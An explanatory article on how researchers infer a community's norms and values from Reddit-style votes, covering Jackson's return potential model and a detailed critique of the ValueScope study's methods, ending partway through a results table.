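# Inferring what a community values from its upvotes and other approval signals

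## What votes, norms, preferences and values are

Members of many online communities can react to one another's contributions, such as with an upvote or downvote on Reddit or a like on Facebook. An approval signal is any recorded reaction that rewards or penalises a contribution. Researchers in social science and computing use these signals to estimate a community's norms, roughly what its members approve and disapprove of, and often to draw conclusions about its values.

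On a forum that works like Reddit, a site of separate discussion communities called subreddits, someone asks whether a cheap bicycle lock is worth buying. Someone else replies that it isn't, and that a quick search would have told them so. Over the next day, twelve readers upvote the reply and four downvote it, so the forum shows a net score of 8 (upvotes minus downvotes). That score could have several explanations. The voters may like bluntness, be tired of questions that a search would answer, or simply agree that the lock is bad. The reply may also have scored well because it came early, while the thread still had plenty of readers.

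### How a score comes about

The twelve and the four come from a worked example in *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site and its basic rules. Each user has one vote per post and can switch it from up to down later, so the score keeps changing. Posts with high scores go to the top of the page but sink as they age. If two posts both have a score of 8, one from half an hour ago ranks above one from an hour ago. Comments are scored in the same way. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a comment is ranked only against its siblings, the other replies to the same post or comment.

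Anyone with a Reddit account can vote, and the votes are anonymous. According to Techwalla's *How to See the Downvotes in Reddit*, readers of a post see the net total and a rough percentage of positive votes, but never separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. Some subreddits disable downvoting. Even where it is allowed, people upvote much more than they downvote, as the writing scholar Rebecca Tarsa observed in 2015.

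Subtraction is only one way to turn votes into a ranking. Codidact, a network of question-and-answer communities, orders answers by a weighted share of upvotes, for which Codidact's *Answer scoring and ordering* gives the formula

(u + z²/2) / (u + d + z²)

where u is the number of upvotes, d the number of downvotes and z a constant. The effect is the same as adding z²/2 imaginary votes on each side before taking the percentage, which keeps an answer with a single upvote from scoring a perfect 100%. Codidact's own example compares an answer that has seven upvotes and no downvotes with one that has nine upvotes and two downvotes. On Reddit's arithmetic both stand at 7. On Codidact's the first ranks higher, whatever the value of z. The same clicks can therefore produce a tie on one site and a clear winner on another.

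What a vote officially means also varies. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, asks its users to upvote contributions that show research effort and are useful and clear. Codidact tells voters that, on a religion site, nobody should upvote a post merely because it comes from the "right" denomination. Votes have a looser meaning on Reddit. Pew Research Center defines voting there as a way for users to indicate their opinion of what they have read. Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit’s Rating System* describes a narrower convention, in which users upvote whatever contributes to the conversation, though many users downvote what they disagree with.

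Reddit's own fullest account of voting is in a legal brief asking the US Supreme Court to strike down two state laws on content moderation (Reddit, 2023). Reddit described the downvote as a way for any member to reject "transgressive behavior or low-quality content" as that member understands it, given the subreddit's purpose. It also said that people often vote on viewpoint. For example, a post calling dogs the best pet would do well on r/Dogs and badly on r/Cats. Reddit wanted the court to treat votes as protected expression, so it had a reason to emphasize opinion. Still, it gave both quality and agreement as reasons for the same kind of vote, and readers can't tell from a score of 8 alone which reason voters had.

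Votes also affect what other people see. Content that users keep upvoting rises, while content they downvote becomes less visible, and after enough downvotes Reddit hides it from the default view. People also tend to follow the votes already there. The votes a user receives feed into karma, a public reputation score, and many subreddits refuse posts from users whose karma is below a threshold. Karma is only loosely related to votes, as Android Authority points out, and awards count towards it too.

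Some of this is changing. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Reddit wants to give karma and account age less weight because they shut out too many genuine newcomers. The 2023 brief described the display of content as "primarily driven by humans", but Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026) describes a new homepage that mixes posts from a user's own communities with algorithmic recommendations. A post can now more easily collect votes from people who never subscribed to its community.

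Other approval signals carry different information from votes. On a site with only likes, readers who disapproved can't be distinguished from those who scrolled past. Unlike Reddit's arrows, Facebook's reactions separate amusement from anger. Giving an award takes more deliberate effort than voting, and fewer people do it.

Moderators are volunteers with special powers. Unlike a voter, a single moderator can remove a comment for breaking a rule, whatever its score. A funny meme may climb to the top of r/StarTrekGifs, but moderators on r/DaystromInstitute, which exists for in-depth discussion of Star Trek, will delete it and may ban the person who posted it. Between January and June 2023, volunteer moderators removed about 87 million pieces of content from Reddit, and the company's employees removed another 82 million or so, mostly spam. In its content policy, Reddit treats both moderators'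 rules and users' votes as shaping a community's culture, the rules explicitly and the votes implicitly.

### Norms, preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various people in various situations. These rules need not be written down. Most people, for example, follow an unwritten rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Research on votes mostly uses another sense of the word, which goes back to the psychologist Jay Jackson in the 1960s. In this sense, a norm is a pattern of approval and disapproval, shared to some degree in a group, for the ways a person might behave in a given situation.

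Psychologists also distinguish descriptive norms, what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, what people approve or disapprove of. The two often match, but they can differ. For example, most commenters on a news forum may read only the headline before they reply, though hardly any of them would defend the practice. The descriptive norm is to skip the article, but the injunctive norm is to read it. Counting what people do would reveal the descriptive norm, while votes, if they work as hoped, are evidence about the injunctive norm.

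Cristina Bicchieri's theory, the most influential philosophical account of social norms, ties a norm to what people believe about each other, which votes do not capture directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it, a person follows a norm because she prefers to, on two conditions. She must believe that enough of the relevant group conforms in situations of that kind (an empirical expectation), and that enough of them expect her to conform and perhaps will punish her if she doesn't (a normative expectation). How many is "enough" differs from person to person. If these expectations disappear, so does her preference. In the encyclopedia's example, a large band of thieves moves into a scrupulously honest town, people stop expecting honesty from one another, and in time they see no reason to be honest themselves.

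This explains why brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit and not a social norm. Nearly everybody does it, but they do it regardless of what their neighbours do or expect. It also explains how a norm can survive when few people privately agree with it. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Such mistaken guesses can sustain a rule for a long time, and punishment can help. In public-goods experiments, players who punish one another can keep an inefficient norm in place. Philosophers have used the same framework to explain why duelling and honour killings became stable.

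Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors offered a rival definition in 2013, in which a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that the others do. Votes fit this definition better than Bicchieri's, because an upvote is some evidence of the voter's own attitude, and a public score gives everybody else at least a rough idea of how widely people share it. On Bicchieri's account the upvote is less direct evidence, because a voter's own reaction to a blunt comment differs from her belief about what the others want. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to defining norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, and uses Bicchieri as his example. If he is right, a tally of individual reactions may still be good evidence that a norm exists, but the norm does not consist of those reactions.

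A preference ranks one option above another. A person can have one, and so can a group, once somebody has picked a rule for combining its members' rankings. The upvote on the bicycle-lock reply doesn't rank anything by itself. The ranking comes when someone compares that reply's score of 8 with a gentler reply's 3 and concludes that the group prefers the blunt one. In *VALUESCOPE*, a study of norms and values in Reddit communities, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) call the net score itself "community preference".

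Park and colleagues describe values as the ideals and principles that a community aspires to uphold and that guide how it makes its norms. Slightly more precisely, and leaving aside philosophical theories of value, a value is a standard that people endorse on reflection and use to judge behaviour, including their own preferences. People's preferences can therefore conflict with their values. A reader may laugh at a cruel joke, upvote it, and sincerely say the same evening that the forum has become too cruel. She prefers the joke to a duller comment, but by her own standard she would rather not have that preference.

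People also hold values that they seldom act on. Most people learn in childhood that honesty is good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that studies have often found no correlation between such beliefs and how honestly people behave. Anyone who inferred values from conduct alone would conclude that people who behave dishonestly do not care about honesty. That might be true of some of them, but the rest do value honesty and act on other, stronger motives.

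### From "this was upvoted" to "this community values it"

Suppose a researcher collects thousands of comments like the one about the lock, finds that blunt replies score higher than gentle ones, and concludes that the community values bluntness. This conclusion requires five assumptions.

1. The score responds to the behaviour, and not to its circumstances. Readers who clicked the up arrow were reacting to the bluntness of the reply. They would not have clicked just as readily for a gentle reply with the same advice, posted at the same hour and in the same place on the page.
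2. Those who vote stand for the community. Sixteen people voted on the reply. Others read it and did nothing, and most members never opened the thread. Had all of them voted, they would have divided in roughly the same way.
3. The total deserves the name of a group preference. Subtracting four from twelve counts every vote equally, whether the voter was delighted or faintly amused, and lets an upvote cancel a downvote. The result still has to be a ranking that one can fairly attribute to the group.
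4. What the group approves of is what it values. The members would stand by their approval of bluntness if they thought it over, and would use it as a standard for judging how they and others behave.
5. The link holds when someone aims for the score. Once commenters, or the designers of a computer program that writes comments, know that blunt replies earn votes and set out to earn them, a high score still goes with whatever the community valued in the first place.

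Different conclusions require different assumptions from the list. Describing an injunctive norm requires only the first three, because an injunctive norm is simply a pattern of approval. Claims about what the community values also require the fourth, and using the score as a target requires the fifth.

Researchers accept or overlook these conditions because votes are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. A proper survey of even one community takes money and willing respondents, and most communities will never get one. Votes also record members' reactions to actual comments, whereas a questionnaire asks people to imagine one. What people do in real situations can differ greatly from the attitudes they express. In 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported tolerant treatment of Chinese people in the United States at a time when anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread.

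In some communities, asking members to label good and bad replies may be ethically fraught as well as expensive, and outsiders may misjudge what is appropriate. Gerard and Volkova (2026) address these problems in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, working with support forums for people with eating disorders and Russian-language forums that document a war. They instead use what each community already accepts, engages with and leaves up. They warn against treating that acceptance as endorsement or consent, since it reflects the values of "those who are most able or willing to participate".

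## Jackson's return potential model

Jay Jackson developed his method of measuring norms over about ten years of field studies, mostly in offices and hospitals. In *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, Jackson (1963) objected that writers on social roles treated norms as things a group either has or lacks. He wanted to find out to what degree a norm exists in a group, and in what form.

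Jackson used "norm" to mean a pattern of approval and disapproval. Each norm concerns one behaviour dimension in a defined situation. A behaviour dimension is a quality of behaviour that varies by degree, such as how harshly a commenter criticises. For each degree, Jackson asked how much the other members of the group would approve or disapprove of somebody behaving that way. He called this approval or disapproval the "return" on the act.

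The return potential curve plots the average return on the vertical axis against the degree of behaviour on the horizontal axis, with indifference at zero. People often use "norm" for the curve's highest point, the behaviour that the group likes best. Jackson preferred to call the whole curve the norm, because it also covers what the group tolerates and what it condemns.

Expecting something can just mean predicting it. A clerk may expect a colleague to come back late from lunch and not mind at all. Jackson left out such predictions and measured only how much people care what somebody does, so his curve describes an injunctive norm.

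### The questionnaire

Jackson's largest example is a study of authority in four state mental hospitals. Each item began with a situation involving a staff member. In one, a patient whose wife is visiting asks his staff psychiatrist whether he can go home with her for three days. In another, the business manager learns that the hospital could save a lot of money by buying uniform pyjamas and work clothes for the patients. Six possible acts followed, each more authoritative than the last, and respondents rated every act on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly". Staff at all levels, from attendants to superintendents, could fill in the questionnaire. Its 42 situations required 252 ratings and took each person about an hour.

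The hospital study used one behaviour dimension in many situations. In a study of a telephone company, Jackson instead examined one job, that of the "service representative", on many dimensions. One dimension was whether she keeps to the allotted times for breaks and lunch. It ran in steps from hardly ever overstaying to almost always overstaying, and respondents said how much they would approve or disapprove of each step if it were her typical behaviour.

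Jackson warned against defining the situation too generally, since the same act can mean different things in different circumstances. For example, a forum's members might welcome a harsh review of a photograph whose owner asked for one, but be appalled by the same review under a picture of someone's late father. Averaging their reactions would misrepresent both cases. Jackson also acknowledged that researchers choose behaviour dimensions mostly by intuition unless they try to be exhaustive, and he expected two investigators to end up with somewhat different lists even after long observation.

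Jackson assumed that a written rule regulates behaviour only to the extent that members' own approval and disapproval reflect it. He compared the curves with hospitals' written procedures to see where they differed.

### Reading the curve

Suppose members of a photography forum fill in such a questionnaire. A newcomer has posted a picture and asked for criticism, and the members rate five possible replies from -4 (disapprove highly) to +4 (approve highly). The replies and ratings are invented.

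| Step | Reply | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises the picture and mentions no faults | +0.5 |
| 2 | Points out the faults gently | +2.0 |
| 3 | Points out the faults bluntly | +1.5 |
| 4 | Mocks the picture | -1.0 |
| 5 | Insults the photographer | -2.5 |

The curve is highest at step 2, so gentle criticism is the point of maximum return. In Jackson's hospital study, this point differed significantly across hospitals, staff groups and kinds of situation.

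Steps 1 to 3 have positive averages, so they make up the range of tolerable behaviour. Jackson took this idea from the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who thought of a norm as a range and not a single ideal. Jackson found the range hard to use for anything but description, because its size depends on how the scale is divided. If the questionnaire had split mockery into mild and cruel mockery, three of six steps would be tolerable instead of three of five, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

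Intensity is a measure of how strongly the group feels about the behaviour, whichever way the feeling goes. It is the average distance of the curve from indifference, so the minus signs drop out:

(0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 2.5) / 5 = 1.5

The highest possible value on this scale is 4. Jackson found striking differences in intensity between institutions, and took them to suggest that some regulate their members' behaviour more than others.

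The potential return difference keeps approval and disapproval apart. It is the sum of the positive averages minus the total size of the negative ones:

(0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5) - (1.0 + 2.5) = +0.5

The forum leans very slightly towards reward. Jackson thought that positive values across many situations might indicate a supportive climate, and negative values a punitive one. However, the result depends heavily on which acts the questionnaire includes. Adding a sixth reply that threatens the photographer, with a mean return of -4, would lower the potential return difference from +0.5 to -3.5, even though the forum would be no more punitive than before. Comparisons between groups are therefore safest when all the groups rated the same acts, as the hospitals did.

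### Agreement and strength of feeling

All these figures come from averages, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Step 2's mean of +2.0 could come from every member giving it +2, or from half giving it +4 and the other half 0. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, where everyone is 2 points from the mean.

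Crystallisation is Jackson's term for how far the members agree. He defined it through the average discrepancy between all pairs of members, but in practice he calculated it by adding up the variances at every step of the curve. The two methods are nearly equivalent. In a large group split evenly between +4 and 0, half of all pairs differ by 4 points and half don't differ at all, so the average squared difference is 8, which is twice the variance. The resulting number measures disagreement, so it is low when crystallisation is high. Jackson considered the statistic only descriptive and was still looking for refinements. Others have proposed alternatives. *Norm Crystallization* (Krymkowski, Manning and Valliere, 2009), for instance, applied a different measure of agreement to norms in outdoor recreation.

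Agreement alone doesn't show that a norm exists, because people can also agree in not caring. If the photographers rated whether a commenter should sign her replies with her first name, nearly all of them might answer 0, and they would agree almost perfectly without having a norm. Jackson expected the highest agreement on matters that a group regards as personal. He proposed that a norm clearly exists where crystallisation and intensity are both high, so that members feel the same way and feel it strongly.

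Jackson saw signs in his data that agreement and intensity were negatively related in at least some of the hospitals. Staff felt strongly about how authoritatively someone should act when they disagreed about it, but not when they agreed. This is surprising because disagreement tends to lower the intensity index. If half the staff rate an act +4 and half rate it -4, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared. If online communities are similar, the behaviour that provokes the most feeling may be the behaviour on which a community has no common standard.

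Agreement also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the group. For some kinds of problem, Jackson found what looked like a single norm across the whole state hospital system. For others, each hospital had its own norm, and different groups of staff often had different norms. If a researcher pools the answers of two groups with clear but opposite standards, they will look like one group with no standard.

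In the telephone company, Jackson compared each employee's ratings with the supervisors' averages, then squared the differences and added them up to get an index of "dissidence". Across many situations, employees as a group hardly differed from their supervisors in how they saw the job. Individual employees varied considerably, though, and their dissidence was related to some aspects of how they did their work.

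### Rights and duties

Jackson also used his curves to explain what it means to have a right or a duty. If someone has a right to do something, others will accept it but need not praise it. He expected the curve for a right to stay barely above indifference up to the limit of what is legitimate, and then to drop steeply. On the photography forum, a member is allowed to ask for a second round of comments on the same picture. Nobody gives her credit for asking, but if she asks again every day for a week, the others soon become hostile.

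A duty has a different curve. Leaving it undone brings strong disapproval, doing it may bring considerable approval, and doing more than it requires may bring even more. Suppose members of the forum must name the photographer whenever they post somebody else's picture. A post without the name might get an average return of -3, a post with the name +1, and a post that also adds a short history of the picture +2.5. These numbers are also invented, and Jackson's own two curves were sketches of what one should expect, not results from his surveys.

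If the sketches are right, the act that a group rewards most need not be the one it insists on most. The group gives the most approval for the picture's history but can do without it, while it insists on the photographer's name, which earns only +1. The same is true across different kinds of behaviour. A witty caption might get +3 where a plain one gets 0, so wit earns three times as much approval as naming the photographer. But a dull caption offends nobody, while a missing name loses the poster 3 points. Ranking this forum's norms by their highest returns would put wit well above giving credit, which most members would probably find absurd. To see what a group insists on, one has to know how it would react if the act were missing.

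### Later surveys

Researchers have since used the model beyond hospitals and offices. In *Normative Power and Conflict Potential*, Jackson (1975) extended it with the two measures named in the title, which he regarded as complementary properties of every system of norms. He applied them to the telephone company, the four hospitals and the acceptance of a new nursing role.

Glynn and Huge (2007), in *Opinions as Norms*, calculated normative power as intensity multiplied by crystallisation. This requires scoring crystallisation so that more agreement gives a higher number, the reverse of Jackson's 1963 index. When people are all indifferent, intensity is zero, so normative power is zero however well they agree. Glynn and Huge asked people in a telephone survey for their own opinions of several ways of communicating, and used normative power to predict how often people use each one. They also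 connected normative power with the social costs that people attach to stepping outside the accepted range. They concluded that the strength of opinion and the agreement behind it influence what people do. Some of the influence could run from behaviour to opinion, however, because people may come to approve of what they already do.

In a larger study, *Norms and their relationship to behavior in worksite settings*, Linnan, LaMontagne and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,541 employees at 16 manufacturing sites about several kinds of health behaviour. The two ingredients varied by topic. Feelings were strongest about safe work practices and smoking, while agreement was highest about safe work practices alone. Healthy eating had the least normative power. This fits Jackson's argument that people make demands on one another where they depend on one another, since a factory worker has more reason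 to care about a colleague's carelessness with a machine than about what the colleague eats.

*Using Jackson's Return Potential Model to Explore the Normativeness of Recycling* (Nolan, 2015) is particularly useful for thinking about votes because it compares what people approve of with what they commonly do. Nolan asked recycling experts and university students how much they approved or disapproved of different levels of recycling. Both groups approved of high levels and disapproved of low ones, but they were indifferent to partial recycling, which is what the students and most Americans do. Nolan argues that this lack of disapproval may partly explain why people recycle less than they think they should. Both groups were chosen because they were easy to reach, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold for the general public. Still, the study shows that people can be largely indifferent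 to the most common behaviour. On a forum with the same pattern, most contributions would attract little reaction, and most of the votes would go to the exceptions.

Researchers in outdoor recreation adopted the model to turn park visitors' preferences into standards for managing parks. In the early 1990s, some of them questioned whether these surveys measure norms. Their doubt is reasonable on Bicchieri's account, since a hiker who disapproves of crowded trails may simply dislike crowds. Jackson's standard questions can't settle the matter because they cover only the respondent's own reaction. At the telephone company, though, he also asked employees how they thought others would feel. Their accuracy was related to their position in the office's informal communication network.

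### From questionnaires to votes

Jackson called the return "potential" because he wanted to describe a situation before anyone had acted in it. His respondents rated every degree of a behaviour, including degrees that hardly anyone would choose, whereas votes exist only for what somebody posted.

Suppose, for example, that members of the photography forum never mock or insult newcomers because everyone knows how strongly others would disapprove. Even in the best case, where votes on the other replies match the mean returns exactly, a researcher would see only steps 1 to 3, with averages of +0.5, +2.0 and +1.5. She would get the point of maximum return right and slightly underestimate intensity, at 1.33 instead of 1.5. But her potential return difference would be +4.0 instead of +0.5, so a forum that relies on disapproval almost as much as on approval would appear to use no disapproval at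 all. She would also find no upper limit to the harshness that members tolerate.

This problem is worst for duties. If every member names the photographer, no post gets downvoted for leaving the name out. The better a prohibition works, the less evidence of it the votes contain. Conversely, many downvotes on a forum may mean that its members judge harshly, or just that many visitors behave badly.

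Another difference is that Jackson's respondents rated typical behaviour, whereas voters react to everything about one particular comment. The same respondents also rated all the steps, but different people may vote on a gentle reply and a blunt one. And a questionnaire asks for feelings that people might otherwise keep to themselves. Jackson observed that members of a group sometimes feel strongly and agree with each other but don't show it, because groups also have norms about showing approval and disapproval. In a community that frowns on downvoting, a comment may score 0 even if it caused a good deal of irritation.

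To derive Jackson's curve from votes, a researcher therefore has to work out how a community would have received comments that nobody wrote. Park and colleagues, who apply his model to Reddit, acknowledge that they lack these "alternative behaviors" and use a language model to write them.

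## How ValueScope estimates approval curves from Reddit votes

ValueScope uses language models to set out acts at every degree of a behaviour and to estimate how a group would receive each one, both of which Jackson did with a questionnaire. Park and colleagues applied it to comments from 2019 to 2023 in 13 subreddits, three about gender (r/askmen, r/askwomen and r/asktransgender), three about politics (r/democrats, r/republican and r/libertarian), three about science and four about finance. They used only comments that reply directly to a post.

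To find behaviour dimensions, ValueScope used OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort the 5,000 largest subreddits into 30 topics and name the qualities that stand out in each topic's discussions. People who knew the subreddits then helped narrow the list to six: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. Each dimension runs between two opposites, such as rude and polite, so that few comments fall outside it.

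### Degree as a share of comparisons won

Putting an exact number on a comment's formality is hard, but picking the more formal of two comments is easier. ValueScope therefore uses a small classifier that compares comments in pairs. A comment's degree is its win rate, the share of comparisons that it wins. For n comments in a numbered list, the degree of comment k is

φ′ₖ = [ Σ(i<k) βᵢₖ + Σ(i>k) (1 − βₖᵢ) ] / (n − 1)

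where βᵢⱼ is 1 if comment j is more formal than comment i, and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts k's wins over comments earlier in the list, and the second its wins over later ones. Take four invented comments:

| No. | Comment | Wins | Degree of formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | ty! | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Thank you for taking the time to explain this. | 3 of 3 | 1 |
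| 4 | thanks, got it | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

For comment 3, β₁₃ and β₂₃ are both 1 because it is more formal than comments 1 and 2. β₃₄ is 0 because comment 4 is less formal, so 1 − β₃₄ adds another 1. Dividing the total of 3 by the three comparisons gives a degree of 1. Comparing every pair is infeasible with around a million comments per subreddit, so ValueScope used at least 30 random comparisons for each comment.

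Park and colleagues prove that the win rate ranks comments correctly if the individual comparisons are correct, but it doesn't measure how far apart the comments are. If comment 3 were much more formal, its degree would still be 1. A comment's win rate also depends on the other comments in the pool. Adding three more comments like "ty!" would raise "Thank you." from 0.67 to 0.83. Since each topic had its own classifiers and pool, a score of 0.7 in politics may not represent the same formality as 0.7 in finance.

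The researchers trained the classifiers on GPT-4's labels for 1,250 pairs per topic and dimension. Verbosity needed no classifier because they measured it by counting characters. To check the labels, three graduate students who knew the subreddits judged 450 pairs on each of the other five dimensions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, averaged 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest, at 0.40, for supportiveness and sarcasm in the finance forums. The classifiers' agreement with the students' majority verdict ranged from 67% of pairs for sarcasm in finance to 93% for humour in science. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the final version of each classifier by its accuracy on the same pairs.

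### Five versions of every comment

Park and colleagues next generated comments that members had not written. They took 50,000 comments from each subreddit, had a small version of Meta's Llama 3 rewrite them at five degrees of each dimension, and told it to keep the meaning the same. For supportiveness, the degrees were very toxic, somewhat toxic, neutral, somewhat supportive and very supportive. Automatic filters then discarded about a third of the rewrites because they were refusals, sounded unnatural or strayed too far from the original.

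People familiar with the forums compared 195 of the surviving rewrites with their originals and judged that 86% had at least roughly the same meaning. They thought that humans had written half of the rewrites and 81% of the originals, and that 71.3% of the rewrites and 91% of the originals could plausibly appear in the subreddit.

Some rewrites will inevitably seem out of place, because the method needs kinds of comments that members avoid, such as very rude ones in a polite forum. But the results differed greatly by topic. In science, 91% of the rewrites seemed to fit and 78% passed as human, compared with only 58% and 13% in politics. Annotators said in interviews that a "politically correct" tone often revealed that a comment was machine-written. The politics curves are therefore based largely on comments that don't sound like anything a member would post.

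The rewrites also had to change the intended quality in the right direction. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, classified 90% of them as doing so. ValueScope's own classifiers did the same for 80%, but for only 64% of the sarcasm rewrites, where guessing would give 50%. A rewrite may also change other qualities, which is a possible confound.

### Predicting votes that nobody cast

Since nobody voted on the rewrites, Park and colleagues trained a model for each subreddit to predict a comment's net score from its text, the title of the post and the time. They started from DialogRPT, a reply-ranking model already trained on 133 million Reddit examples. They excluded edited or deleted comments and those posted more than a day after the original post.

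To test the models, they used pairs of real comments and counted how often a model correctly predicted which one had scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracy depended on what information the models received:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 61.7% |
| Comment and post title | 66.1% |
| Comment, post title and time | 73.9% |
| All of these and the author | 73.5% |

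Much of the model's headline accuracy of 73.9% comes from information about when people posted. ValueScope keeps the post and the time fixed when it compares a comment with its rewrite, so only the model's response to the wording matters. The comment-only accuracy of 61.7% is a better guide to how much the model can learn from wording, though it reflects what a comment is about as well as its style. Averaging over thousands of comments will cancel out random errors but not consistent ones, such as giving all stiffly written comments too high a score.

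Nobody tested the predictions on rewrites either. The annotators judged whether a rewrite could appear in the forum, not how members would vote on it. Jackson's method would be a reasonable check. Researchers could show members a few hundred originals and rewrites, ask how much they approve of each, and compare the answers with the predicted scores.

The models learned to predict the logarithm of a comment's net score, which keeps a few hugely popular comments from dominating. But only positive numbers have a logarithm, and Park and colleagues do not explain how they handled comments that scored zero or less, which provide the clearest evidence of what a community dislikes.

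### From "ty!" to "thank you"

The last step combines the two measurements. In the paper's example, the original comment, "ty!", has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2, while the rewrite, "thank you", has a formality of 0.4 and a predicted score of 5. Both express gratitude to the same person at the same time, so Park and colleagues attribute the gain of 3 to the extra 0.2 of formality. They repeat this for all the rewrites, group them by the size of the change in degree, and average the changes in predicted score within each group. The plotted scores are z-scores, so the unit is a standard deviation, not a vote.

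The resulting curve looks like Jackson's, but his horizontal axis showed how authoritative an act was, while ValueScope's shows how much more or less formal a rewrite is than its original, from about -0.8 to +0.8. An increase of 0.2 could turn a very casual comment into a fairly casual one, or a formal comment into a very formal one, and the curve averages the two cases.

Averaging over comments can hide a norm completely. Suppose members of a forum prefer a formality of 0.5 and take off one point for every 0.1 that a comment is above or below it. Half of their comments are at 0.3 and half at 0.7. Adding 0.2 brings the first half to the ideal, a gain of 2 points, but moves the second half to 0.9, a loss of 2 points, so the average change is zero. Subtracting 0.2 has the same result with the halves reversed. The curve would be flat from -0.2 to +0.2, even though the members have a clear preference.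 For the same reason, the highest point on such a curve shows which change would raise approval most on average, not which degree of formality members consider ideal.

Park and colleagues also plotted the original comments by their actual degree and the votes they received. Those plots have Jackson's axes, but a formal comment can differ from a casual one in topic, timing and much else. The original comments are also unevenly spread, since most in r/askscience, for example, are serious, while most in its parody, r/shittyaskscience, are sarcastic. Plotting each rewrite's predicted score against its own degree, as the paper's formal definition of the curve suggests, would come closer to Jackson's idea.

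### Formality, support and the forum rules

In all three politics forums, predicted approval hardly changes between neutral and more formal comments but drops steeply as comments become more casual. Democrats and Republicans have similar curves on several dimensions, while r/libertarian favors formal, supportive and wordy comments more strongly.

In the science forums, toxic rewrites do badly and supportive ones do well. The effect is stronger in r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, than in r/shittyaskscience. This is plausible, but readers of r/askscience may be rewarding answers as much as kindness. The rewriting model's instructions described a somewhat supportive comment as one whose writer usually "makes an effort to answer the question".

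The least expected result is that r/wallstreetbets, which is famous for profane jargon and reckless trades, shows the strongest disapproval of casual and rude comments among the four finance forums. Its members may dislike rudeness more than outsiders think. Alternatively, Llama's imitations of rude traders may be unconvincing and so score low with a model trained on real comments. The published checks can't distinguish between these explanations.

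Park and colleagues support their curves mainly by comparing them with earlier research and with the forums' own rules. For politics, they cite rules such as "no trolling" and "no spamming". But these rules don't govern how formally members write, since a troll can use perfect sentences and a comment like "lol" isn't spam. The 13 subreddits and six dimensions also produce 78 curves, so some will match a forum's rules by chance.

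ValueScope's findings on humour in r/askscience show why a match between a forum's estimated preferences and its rules proves little. In the main text, ValueScope reports that the forum prefers serious comments and connects this with its ban on jokes and memes. In an appendix, it reports that the forum has a significantly stronger preference for humorous comments than the other two science forums. It calls this "seemingly counter-intuitive" and suggests that a comment which is funny and still follows the rules is probably a good one. If the rules can explain both preferences, agreement with them is weak evidence for either.

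*The Language of Approval* (2025) compared the language features that get positive feedback on Reddit with the guidelines of five subreddits, and found that the guidelines seldom mention those features. An approval curve could therefore be correct even if no written rule matches it.

### Reward and punishment

The potential return difference was positive for every topic, largest in the gender forums and smallest in politics. Park and colleagues interpret the positive values as a sign that communities regulate themselves mainly through reward. They suggest that politics forums may reward members less because of their rules against coordinated voting.

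ValueScope doesn't specify which scores it adds up. If it uses predicted net scores, Reddit users' general habit of upvoting could produce the whole result. Suppose the predicted score is 2 for the most casual comments and 4 for the most formal. Every point on the curve would then count as reward and none as punishment, even though members prefer formality.

If ValueScope instead used the standardised changes plotted in its curves, the upvoting habit would mostly cancel out, because it raises the scores of originals and rewrites alike. But zero would then mean that a rewrite does as well as its original, whereas in Jackson's surveys it meant that members did not care. A positive total would show only that the predicted gains from rewriting outweigh the predicted losses, which has no obvious connection with reward and punishment. On either reading, the finding is not good evidence of a supportive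 atmosphere. The calculation also leaves out removals by moderators, the harshest penalty most comments face.

The contrast between gender and politics may also have a technical explanation. Given the comment and the post title, the models averaged about 68% accuracy in the gender forums and 64% in the politics forums. A model that poorly distinguishes good comments from bad will predict a middling score for most of them, which flattens the curve and shrinks any total calculated from it.

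### Which norms change

Jackson thought that strong feelings combined with little agreement made conflict likely. Park and colleagues tested whether this combination also predicts change, using intensity and crystallisation (the level of agreement) in 2019–2020 to predict how far intensity would shift by 2021–2023. They found that norms with high intensity and low agreement changed more.

ValueScope's measures differ from Jackson's. His intensity ignored whether members approved or disapproved, while ValueScope uses the average predicted score at a given degree, so an act that members hate gets a low value. For crystallisation, ValueScope follows the worksite survey by Linnan and colleagues, but that survey had answers from individual employees. ValueScope has only one predicted total per comment, so it measures how much those totals vary between comments. Two equally blunt comments can get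 different scores because one contains better advice, even if every member feels the same about bluntness. A forum that is bitterly split over blunt comments might give all of them scores near zero, which would look like perfect agreement.

The definition of the outcome is also a problem. Park and colleagues define change as earlier intensity minus later intensity, so earlier intensity is part of what they are trying to predict. Suppose no norm ever changed, and each measurement were a fixed level plus a chance fluctuation of the same typical size in both periods. Unusually high measurements would still tend to be followed by lower ones, an effect called regression to the mean, so earlier intensity would appear to predict change. Its coefficient would equal the share of the variation in measured intensity that is due to chance, and R², the share of the variation in change that earlier intensity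 explains, would be half that coefficient.

The table sets this benchmark beside the published results.

| Dimension | Coefficient of intensity | R² expected with no real change | R² with intensity alone | R² with agreement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
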